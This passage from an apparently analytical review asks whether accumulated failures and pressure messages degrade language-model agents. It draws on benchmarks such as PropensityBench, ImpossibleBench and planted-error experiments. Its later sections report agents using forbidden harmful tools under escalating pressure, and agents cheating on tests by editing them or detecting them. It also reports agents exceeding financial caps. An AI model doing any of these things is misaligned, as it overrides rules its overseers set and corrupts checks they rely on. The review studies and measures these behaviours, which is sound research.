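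Two interventions reduced the share of runs that ended in loops. When the harness adjusted the randomness of the model's choices, the share fell from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and from 26.7% to 22.9% for the smaller Klear-8B-SFT. When the harness summarised the history, the share fell to 9.6% and 24.5% respectively. The slow build-up resembles a growing sum, but a model that copies its own earlier actions would produce the same pattern, and growing context length alone might too.

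### Windup by name

At least one coding-agent tool uses the term "integral windup" for its own loop. External Ralph is an open-source program that runs a coding agent repeatedly until a task is complete. According to its *PID Control Layer Documentation*, it updates a running sum after each iteration:

new I = 0.9 × I + error + penalty for repeated obstacles − credit for lessons learned.

The error is mainly the unfinished share of the task, but poor quality and error messages add to it. The program keeps I between −1 and 5, which the documentation describes as anti-windup. The factor of 0.9 also protects against windup by making old errors fade.

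Without progress the error is 1, and I rises to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and then 3.44, ignoring penalties and credits. When I exceeds 3, the program flags windup and begins switching to a "recovery" setting, which raises the proportional gain from 0.5 to 1.0 and the integral gain from 0.15 to 0.4. Industrial anti-windup methods stop the sum from growing or reduce it, whereas External Ralph gives it more weight. *Ralph External Epic #26* (2026), a design document for the tool, adds that a high control signal makes the next prompt more urgent. The tool can also recommend a change of strategy or ask a person to review the work.

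The formula can produce a delay like the one in the worked example. Suppose I is at its cap of 5 when the obstacle disappears, and the agent quickly completes 80% of the task and then progresses slowly. The error is now 0.2, so I falls to 4.7, then 4.43, and drops below 3 only after 11 iterations. Because the error is never negative, the sum falls only as old errors fade and through the small credits. The documentation includes no test results, so it is unclear whether this delay affects what the agent does.

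*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) also uses the term windup, but for a different kind of AI system, an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent samples its actions around an average, which can drift past the limit on actions during training. If it drifts far enough, almost every sampled action lies beyond the limit and the agent effectively stops exploring.

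*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) uses a controller to steer a language model's internal activity while it generates an answer. The controller stops integrating whenever its command reaches the maximum, a form of conditional integration. In the reported runs, the command could reach that maximum only after the model's answer had already settled, so the safeguard had little chance to affect it. No published experiment appears to have tested language-model agents for integral windup by name.

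### Four explanations for the effects of failure

Experiments on failing agents mostly measure something simpler than windup, such as how often the next action is wrong. Several mechanisms could raise that rate. In the formulas below, y is the measured outcome, y₀ is its value for the same agent and task with no failures in the context, and a, b, c and d are positive constants.

**Accumulation** is the explanation closest to windup. The effect grows with the number of failures in the context, F, whatever caused them:

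y = y₀ + a × F.

If each failure adds one percentage point to the chance of a wrong action, 20 failures add 20 points. In a true integrator, later successes would offset the failures. The formula would be y = y₀ + a × (F − k × S), where y is the chance of a wrong action, y₀ is that chance before any failures, a is the increase per failure, F is the number of failures, S is the number of later successes, and k is how much of a failure each success cancels. If k is zero, successes cancel nothing and the effect lasts as long as the failures stay in the context.

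**Self-reinforcing error** depends on the model's own mistakes, M:

y = y₀ + b × M, where y is the chance of a mistake and each new mistake adds 1 to M.

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Because of this feedback, the average chance of a mistake grows by a factor of (1 + b) at every step, as long as it stays well below 100%. With a starting chance of 5% and b = 0.05, it reaches 13% after 20 steps and 35% after 40. An experiment with an external obstacle can separate self-conditioning from accumulation, because F rises but M does not when a server rejects a correct request.

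**Reaction to the latest message** has no memory beyond one step:

y = y₀ + c × R, where R is 1 if the latest message reports a failure or presses the agent, and 0 otherwise.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, developed a model of this type for agents that retry whole tasks. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every attempt that follows a failure succeeds with a lower probability, p₁, whether there has been one failure or ten. The chance of success within K attempts is then

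1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K − 1).

Yang applied the formula to a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of its tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the actual result if p₁ is 11.3%, and Yang attributes the drop to failed attempts left in the context.

This match is weak evidence, because Yang chose p₁ to reproduce the only number the formula is checked against. The tasks that remain after a first attempt are also likely to be harder, which alone would lower p₁. In Yang's data, another agent, USEagent, started each attempt with a fresh context. It solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7% within five. Fitting the formula to those figures gives a p₁ of about 7%, a large drop from 33.2% even though the agent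 carried no failures forward.

**Context length** ignores what the text contains:

y = y₀ + d × L, where L is the length of the context.

In a guide, OpenAI recommends trimming or compressing an agent's history, saying that a focused context improves the agent's choice of tools and reduces retries and cascading failures. Trimming shortens the history but also removes failures from it, so an improvement afterwards could come from the shorter length or from the removal of accumulated failures.

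The explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes the history:

| Explanation | Ten failures instead of one | A success after ten failures | Equally long history of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Larger effect | Effect shrinks only if successes cancel failures | No effect |
| Self-reinforcing error | Larger effect if the model made the mistakes | Effect remains and may grow | No effect |
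| Latest message | Same effect | Effect disappears | No effect |
| Context length | Larger effect because the text is longer | Effect grows slightly | Same effect |

More than one mechanism may operate at once, and they are hard to separate using records of ordinary agent runs. As an agent fails, the number of failures, the number of mistakes and the length of the context usually rise together, and the latest message usually reports a failure. An experiment to separate them has to change one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, for example by replacing failed actions with successful ones of the same length. It also has to use the same tasks in both conditions, because otherwise the agents with more failures may have had harder tasks.

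## Does a history of failures make an agent perform worse?

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when earlier failures have no influence on later steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, regardless of what came before, its chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake is 0.99^69, or about 50%. A failure history acts like an integrator's sum only if it lowers the agent's chance of getting later steps right.

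In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long tasks. They treat independent errors as a baseline and conclude that no validated general theory explains the departures from it. One departure comes from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but some runs broke down and rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the context was.

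Because records of ordinary runs can't separate the possible causes, several research groups have edited the history itself.

### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the total. The models were almost perfect at looking up and adding when tested on each separately.

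Keeping the total was harder. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. Updates also became less likely to be correct as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. The cause could be the growing context or self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of past errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they supplied, controlling the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so length could not explain differences in accuracy.

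Both causes mattered. Even after a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but this loss was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further as the error rate rose, even in those three models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

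No message in this experiment tells the model that it has failed, so the wrong answers alone are enough to cause the effect. But the experiment doesn't show whether it matters how many there are. Raising the error rate from 10% to 50% increases the number of wrong answers before turn 100 from about 10 to about 50, but it also makes the most recent answer five times as likely to be wrong, so a model that reacted only to its last answer would also get worse as the error rate rose.

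### Models that think before answering

Thinking models write out their reasoning before each answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Training that rewards success may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The harness also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model may approach each turn more independently. They read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers.

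That observation is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. An answer counts as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total is wrong, so a model that ignored a planted total and added up all the words again should score badly. In any case, the models never had to rely on the planted answers, because they could find every number they needed in the dictionary and the list of words.

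Asking a model to reason step by step, without the special training, did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models still got worse as the error rate rose, even when the researchers wrote faulty reasoning to match the planted answers. This test is harder to interpret because the old reasoning had to stay in the context, or the models stopped reasoning altogether. Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first but used up its context sooner, and it made almost no difference to the thinking Qwen3 models.

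Thinking protects models much less against a wrong solution that includes its working. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two incorrect drafts. They prompted the models to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models on ten hard problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

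| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5's score fell by at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about 4. Cheng and colleagues tested these two models only on mathematics. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B lost far more on most tasks, although thinking had protected models of the same family in the running-sum test. Thinking probably helped less here because a model has to read a draft's whole argument to check it, whereas the planted totals were single numbers.

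The length that drafts add to the context can't be the main cause, because correct drafts generally improved performance, though the study did not test neutral text of the same length. Labelling a draft as incorrect did not remove the effect. In the Game of 24, a number puzzle, models that were shown a wrong draft produced solutions closer to it in structure than the solutions they produced without a draft.

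Cheng and colleagues also ran a loop in which GPT-OSS-20B received its previous attempt, right or wrong, and tried again. Its accuracy declined gradually over the iterations. When the model instead made separate attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

### Failure and success in ordinary agent runs

Keeping a running sum is very different from what agents usually do, so Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks, using other researchers' published annotations. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants).

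These figures are rough. The researchers looked for annotations that described an agent repeating earlier mistakes or misjudging its progress because of them, but an agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea. All the runs had failed, so there is no rate for successful runs to compare with.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of an agent's history consists of failure:

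error token density = tokens in failed actions and their error messages ÷ all tokens in the history.

Qwen3-8B played each ALFWorld game four times, with at most 20 turns per run. It succeeded in 40.1% of the runs with no failed actions or error messages in the history, and in 6.7% of the runs where these made up at least 40% of the history's tokens (words and pieces of words). Between those extremes, the success rate was 11.7% to 16.7%.

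Wang and colleagues point out that this correlation can't show causation. Hard tasks produce more errors and fewer successes, even if the errors do no harm. The density is also calculated over the whole run, so it partly reflects the outcome. Suppose two agents each fail twice in their first five turns, with all turns equally long. One completes the task at turn 8, with a density of 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. The other gets stuck and fails 12 more times by turn 20, with a density of 14 ÷ 20 = 70%. The second agent's density is high largely because it got stuck.

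The same problem affects comparisons across models. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs without errors and 33.3% of runs with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 60.2% and 42.9%. Such gaps would appear even if no model's behavior depended on its past errors.

Other correlations point the opposite way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors, one earlier and one later in the same run. Agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of the later errors overall, but from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. Agents may be able to reuse what they learned from the earlier error, or the types of error that tend to recur may be the easiest to fix.

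### Inserting and deleting failed turns

To isolate the effect of the history, Wang and colleagues interrupted ALFWorld runs a quarter or halfway through. They continued each run in several versions, all starting from the same state of the simulated house with the same number of actions left. In some versions they inserted one, two or three failed turns, each with an invalid action and an error message. An invalid action changes nothing in the house, so the insertion affects only the text. In other versions they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. For runs that already contained failures, they also made versions without the most recent one or two.

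The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the unedited history. The extra loss is the difference between the two kinds of insertion.

| Turns changed | Point in the run | Failed turns inserted | Neutral turns inserted | Extra loss from failures | Failed turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 | +2.5 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
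| 2 | Quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 | +20.0 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | +13.6 |
| 3 | Quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 | – |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 | – |

Failed turns did more harm than neutral ones in all six comparisons, so the content of the failures does lower success in this setting. But the effect is small compared with the correlation, where success differed by 33 points between the runs with the fewest and the most errors. The inserted failures were also a substantial share of the agent's history. Adding three after the fifth turn of a 20-turn run, a quarter of the way through, means at least three of the eight turns in the history are failures.

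The gains from deleting two failures come from a different group of runs than the gains from deleting one, so the large gains from deleting two may not be evidence of accumulation. Two failures can be deleted only from a run that has at least two, and an agent that has already failed twice in the first quarter of a run may be stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, which makes it hard to leave a loop unless the input changes, as deletion does. Deletion also shortens the history, and they did not test deleting neutral turns of the same length.

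Removing the record of a failure can also do harm. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) examines how models decide whether to retry a failed tool call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. In Llama models, removing the failed call and its error message led to what they call a "severe stopping failure".

### Does the loss accumulate?

Averaged over the two points in the run, the total loss in the ALFWorld experiment rises from 4.5 points with one inserted failure to 8.5 with three. The loss from neutral turns rises by almost the same amount, from 1.6 to 5.8 points, so the extra loss from failure content hardly changes. It is 2.9 points for one failure, 2.5 for two and 2.8 for three. If the effect accumulated, with each failure adding another 2.9 points, the extra loss for three would be 8.7 points.

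Wang and colleagues repeated the insertions at the quarter point, giving three runs in all. Subtracting the neutral result from the failure result in each run gives these extra losses:

| Turns inserted | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

In every run, the extra loss was larger for one failure than for three. But the repeats used the same tasks and the same inserted text, so their close agreement doesn't show that other tasks would give the same result. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test at the halfway point, where the extra loss rose from 2.0 points for one failure to 2.9 for three. The results are evidence against a steady loss of about three points per failure, but they don't rule out a small increase. They also cover no more than three failures, while a blocked agent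 may have dozens.

Context length, one of the four explanations set out earlier, accounts for most of the growth in the total loss, because neutral turns cause nearly as much. It doesn't account for the extra two to four points.

The explanation that best fits the extra loss is that the agent reacts to the latest message. When the agent resumes, the last thing in its history is an error message, whether the researchers inserted one failure or three. Yang's formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the agent reacts to the latest message.

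If failures accumulate, the extra loss should grow with each one, but the repeated runs do not show this. Accumulation could still be present if the effect reached its maximum after a single failure, like a running sum with a very low clamp. An experiment could distinguish this from a reaction to the latest message by placing several neutral turns between the failures and the point where the agent resumes.

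**Self-reinforcing error** also predicts that more mistakes will have a larger effect. A direct test would count the agent's invalid actions after the insertion, but Wang and colleagues report only whether the agent completed the task. Their design also cannot separate this explanation from accumulation, because each inserted turn is both a failure and an apparent mistake by the agent.

### Repeated answers and irrelevant text

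Mistakes have a growing effect in some conditions. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question several times and inserted the same wrong answer each time, as if the model had given it. In three small open models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10–42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24–62%. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of wrong answers rose.

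The models' errors were mostly copies of the wrong answer planted in the context. When Gemma 2 9B answered a set of hard science questions incorrectly, it gave the planted answer 70% of the time after two repetitions, 90% after five and 99% after ten. Correct answers in the context also made models settle on a single reply. Repetition therefore seems to strengthen whatever answer the context contains, right or wrong.

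The effect may have grown in *Pigeonholing* but not in ALFWorld because Nam and colleagues repeated one answer and never told the model it was wrong, whereas each failed turn in ALFWorld came with an error message. An agent that keeps producing the same faulty code without running tests is closer to the conditions in *Pigeonholing*, while one that receives "permission denied" after each attempt is closer to those in ALFWorld.

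A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. After step 100, he raised one of the model's numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding 1 correctly, so its numbering was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. If we judge each step by whether it updates the previous value correctly, as in the running-sum task, the later steps contain no new errors.

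Serval also found that irrelevant text can cause numbering errors. Without it, the model made none in 8,000 steps. When he put a block of unrelated text before each record, the model made numbering errors in all 20 runs, although the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. A shorter block that listed codes the model had already seen led to numbering errors sooner, so the harm depends on the content of the added text as well as its length.

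The extra loss of two to four points in the ALFWorld result is measured against one particular kind of neutral filler text. The more distracting the filler, the less harmful the failures would look by comparison.

### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models | Thinking | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Qwen3, Gemma3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 | Off; also on for Qwen3 | Correct answers in a history of the same length |
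| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Not stated | Neutral turns of the same length |
| Cheng and colleagues | 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | On | No draft |
| Nam and colleagues | 10 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Up to 2,048 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No earlier answer |
| Serval | Qwen3-8B | Off | No added text or planted error |

Only the ALFWorld experiment in the table uses an agent that acts in a simulated world and receives error messages, and its causal results cover one small model. Wang and colleagues don't say whether thinking was on, but they limited the model to 256 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for thinking. Sinha and colleagues allowed their thinking models 32,000. The ALFWorld result therefore neither contradicts the finding that thinking protects against planted errors nor shows whether that protection extends to agents.

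There is even less evidence on frontier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model in the table, and Nam and colleagues tested it on questions and coding problems, not as an agent. In their coding test, which included Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, five earlier wrong answers lowered accuracy by 36% on average. Accuracy fell far less for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, but those tests used at most two wrong drafts and a different kind of problem. No published study appears to have repeated the ALFWorld insertions with a frontier model from 2026.

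## Do repeated failures and urgent messages push agents into breaking rules?

If the permitted route never works and a forbidden one would, an agent may take the forbidden one, which is worse than failing the task. This is more likely when someone keeps pressing the agent to finish.

If the effect of failures accumulates, an agent that has failed 50 times should be more likely to break a rule at its next step than one that has failed five times. If agents react only to the latest message, the wording of that message should matter rather than the number of failures. Most experiments add failures and urgent messages at the same time, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

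### A permitted tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe and permitted, while the other is harmful and forbidden and uses a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or self-proliferation (an AI system copying or protecting itself without permission). In one scenario, the agent plays a cryptography specialist auditing an encryption gateway. The permitted tool completes the audit, and the forbidden one clears the audit's flags by force. All the tools are simulated, so they do no real harm.

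Each run goes as follows:

1. The agent reads its task, its duties and a warning that names the forbidden tool and describes the damage it would cause.
2. The agent collects the information it needs and calls the permitted tool, which always returns an error. The system tells the agent that the fault lies in the backend and not in its call.
3. The agent can try again, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it gives up, or if 12 turns pass, a message arrives that presses it to finish.
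4. Up to 12 such messages arrive, each more pressing than the last. The agent has up to 12 turns after each one.
5. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or when the turns after the last message run out.

A full run can therefore last 13 × 12 = 156 turns, and the whole history stays in the context. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's future, offers of more power, or hints that nobody is checking.

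In control terms, the permitted tool is stuck at its limit. Unlike a valve, though, the agent can go past its limit, because only a rule keeps it from using the forbidden tool.

Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of runs before any pressure message arrived, and in 46.9% by the highest pressure level. The table shows seven of these models. Its last two columns cover only runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool.

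| Model | Misuse with no pressure (%) | Misuse by the last level (%) | Permitted attempts before misuse | Average level at misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
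| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

A low score without pressure did not reliably predict a low final score. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 started with nearly equal scores but finished 66 points apart.

The agents knew the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they could use the forbidden tool, they answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. The agents also knew that the backend was at fault, and they could give up at any level, so they had no technical reason to keep going.

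Average misuse by the last level rose from 46.9% to 64.2% when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and kept the warning. For o4-mini, the name mattered more than the pressure. The 12 pressure messages raised its misuse from 7.8% to 15.8% under the harmful-sounding name, but the published figures imply that misuse under the harmless-sounding name was about 33% before the first pressure message.

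### Does the risk grow from level to level?

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% looks like accumulation, but the way the score works would produce a rise in any case. A run counts as misuse once the agent has used the forbidden tool, so the score can only go up as the run continues. The first figure covers at most 12 turns and the second up to 156. If 18.6% of agents misused the tool at the start and each of the 12 later levels carried a constant risk of 3.5%, the total would be

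1 − 0.814 × 0.965^12 = 46.9%.

The average result is therefore compatible with a risk per level that is low and never grows.

A more useful measure is the risk at each level, meaning the percentage of agents still following the rule at that level who then break it. We can calculate this from each level's share of a model's total misuse, which Sehwag and colleagues report. Gemini 2.5 Pro misused the tool in 79.0% of runs, and 27.1% of that misuse came at level 1, after the first pressure message, so 21.4% of all runs ended in misuse at level 1. Before that, 36.8% of runs had ended in misuse, leaving 63.2%, so the risk at level 1 was 21.4 ÷ 63.2 = 33.9%.

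The table gives the approximate risk, in per cent, for six models. For GPT-4o at level 0, for example, this method gives 3.9%, while the published score is 4.7%.

| Model | Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 25.9 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 25.8 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
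| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The risk doesn't rise steadily from left to right in any of the 12 models, though it should if failures accumulated and nothing else changed. In most of them, it is highest before or just after the first message and then falls, even though the messages become more extreme.

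The fall could occur even if pressure doesn't wear off, because the agents most prone to breaking the rule do so early, leaving the more resistant ones. Suppose half of the runs have a 40% risk at every level and the other half have none. The risk among the remaining runs is 20% at first, then 15%, then about 11%, although no individual run has become safer. This selection effect could also mask a slow increase in risk within each run, though a strong increase would be harder to mask.

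GPT-4o comes closest to the pattern expected from accumulation. Its risk jumps at the first message, falls to 2.0%, and then climbs to 5.9% at level 6, even though the least resistant runs have already dropped out. But between those levels the messages also become more severe and come from more senior people.

GPT-4o's failures hardly increased. In the runs that ended in misuse, it called the permitted tool an average of 2.7 times and used the forbidden one at an average level of 5.8, so it went through most levels without a new failed call. Over all its runs, it gave up at about half of the levels. Its context filled mostly with pressure messages and its own decisions to stop. For the 12 models together, the average of 2.9 failed calls is close to the maximum of three in the ALFWorld experiment, so PropensityBench provides little evidence about agents that have failed dozens of times.

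### Severity, rank and timing

Each message has a severity from 1 to 9 and a sender rank from 0 (such as an automated notice) to 6 (such as a board member). Severity and rank often rise together early in the run, but they rise alternately in the last five messages, which allows a further check. The table shows the risk in per cent for the four models with the clearest pattern.

| Message | Severity | Sender's rank | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
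|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 9 | 6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

In these models, the risk of breaking the rule rises whenever the severity does and falls whenever only the sender's rank rises. A growing sum of failures can't easily explain why fewer agents break the rule at message 12 than at message 11, even though by then they have been blocked for longer and a more senior person is writing to them.

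A fixed threshold can explain this pattern. Suppose that in some runs the agent breaks the rule once the stated stakes reach 9. It would do so at message 11, where the stakes first reach that level. Message 12 describes equally severe stakes, so few more agents would break the rule there. This explanation requires no memory of earlier failures. The evidence for it is modest, because the differences are small and the other eight models show the pattern only in part or not at all. A language model also wrote the messages, so their wording may not follow the schedule exactly.

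The timing of misuse also suggests a reaction to the latest message. In Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o, more than 90% of misuse came immediately after a pressure message, with no further attempt to use the permitted tool. But about three-quarters of Qwen 3 8B's misuse happened before the first pressure message, so the 90% must either exclude those runs or count the original task as a message. The design also favours immediate reactions, because an agent that gives up receives a pressure message next, and any later change of course is likely to come right after one.

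The kind of pressure made little difference on average. Misuse ranged from 42.8% with offers of power to 49.0% with financial losses. Perhaps any insistent message has much the same effect, or perhaps the failing tool, which all the runs have in common, causes much of the misuse. A comparison group whose agents stayed blocked for all 13 levels but received only neutral messages could help distinguish these explanations. Sehwag and colleagues don't include such a group in the three conditions they compare.

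### Failure without urgency

Researchers can use coding tasks to study failure without urgent messages. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

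In one setting, the agents could submit up to ten solutions and learned after each one which tests had failed. On altered problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, they cheated 38% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they could submit only once. Even this five-point increase may not come from the failures themselves, because more submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat. The repeated attempts with feedback also raised the success rate on the unaltered problems from 80% to 83%.

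A later experiment separates talk of failure from threats. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. The prompt contained no pressure, a condition of repeated failure and criticism, or a threat of shutdown. Two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 240 runs. The other three cheated in these percentages of runs:

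| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro combined |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

Failure had an effect in this comparison and the threat did not, but Ozer and Nti made the comparison after seeing their data. Their preregistered test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was no longer significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

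Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so the prompt apparently described repeated failures that had not happened. If so, a short description of failure was enough to change behaviour, without a long history of commands and error messages. The experiment had only one level of failure, so it did not test whether ten described failures have a larger effect than two, which would suggest accumulation.

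Ozer and Nti later added two other models, whose results show how much the answer depends on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs, so pressure could not raise the rate. Kimi K3 cheated in 69% of runs, but when it did, it usually told the user plainly what it had done.

The effect of failure also depended on how clear the rule was. The agents had read that they should follow the specification, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. In 280 further runs, the researchers also told the agents that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in these runs, with or without repeated failures.

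### Why a repeated request may matter

Ozer and Nti also found that the same sentence can have a much stronger effect as a follow-up than at the start of a conversation. They asked seven models to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, and calculated how steeply each model discounted the future. Telling a model in a new conversation that it was under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold. The same sentence raised the rate 12.6-fold when the models had already answered once and were asked to answer again.

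Their explanation is that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. An urgent reprompt could work in the same way. If an agent has declined to use a forbidden tool and then gets another message telling it to finish, it may take the repetition as a sign that its first answer was wrong. All the pressure messages in PropensityBench are follow-ups of this kind. However, nobody appears to have tested this explanation with agents and forbidden tools.

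Pressure from others doesn't affect every recent model. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares three situations in five simulated economic settings: nobody asks the agent to break a rule, the user asks it to, or another simulated character presses it to. The table shows the percentage of violations for four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Nobody asks | User asks | Another character presses |
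|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| o3-mini | 18.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 |

The two models with the fewest violations broke rules slightly less often under pressure from another character than when nobody asked them to. In one setting, every model refused an open request to exceed a financial cap, but several exceeded it without being asked when they had a target return to reach. A demanding goal can therefore be enough to make an agent break a rule, even without a hostile message or a long series of failures.

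### When the task itself conflicts with the rules

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, use the term "agentic pressure" for the conflict that arises when an agent can't reach its goal within the rules. They describe this pressure as building up as options disappear and resources run out. It would then closely resemble a controller's running sum of past errors.

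The study tested five models on 1,000 tasks adapted from three existing sets of agent problems and a set of medical scenarios. At each step, a checker recorded the share of applicable rules the agent was following. The table shows the average percentage under low and high pressure.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
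| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 46.8 | 22.4 | 32% |
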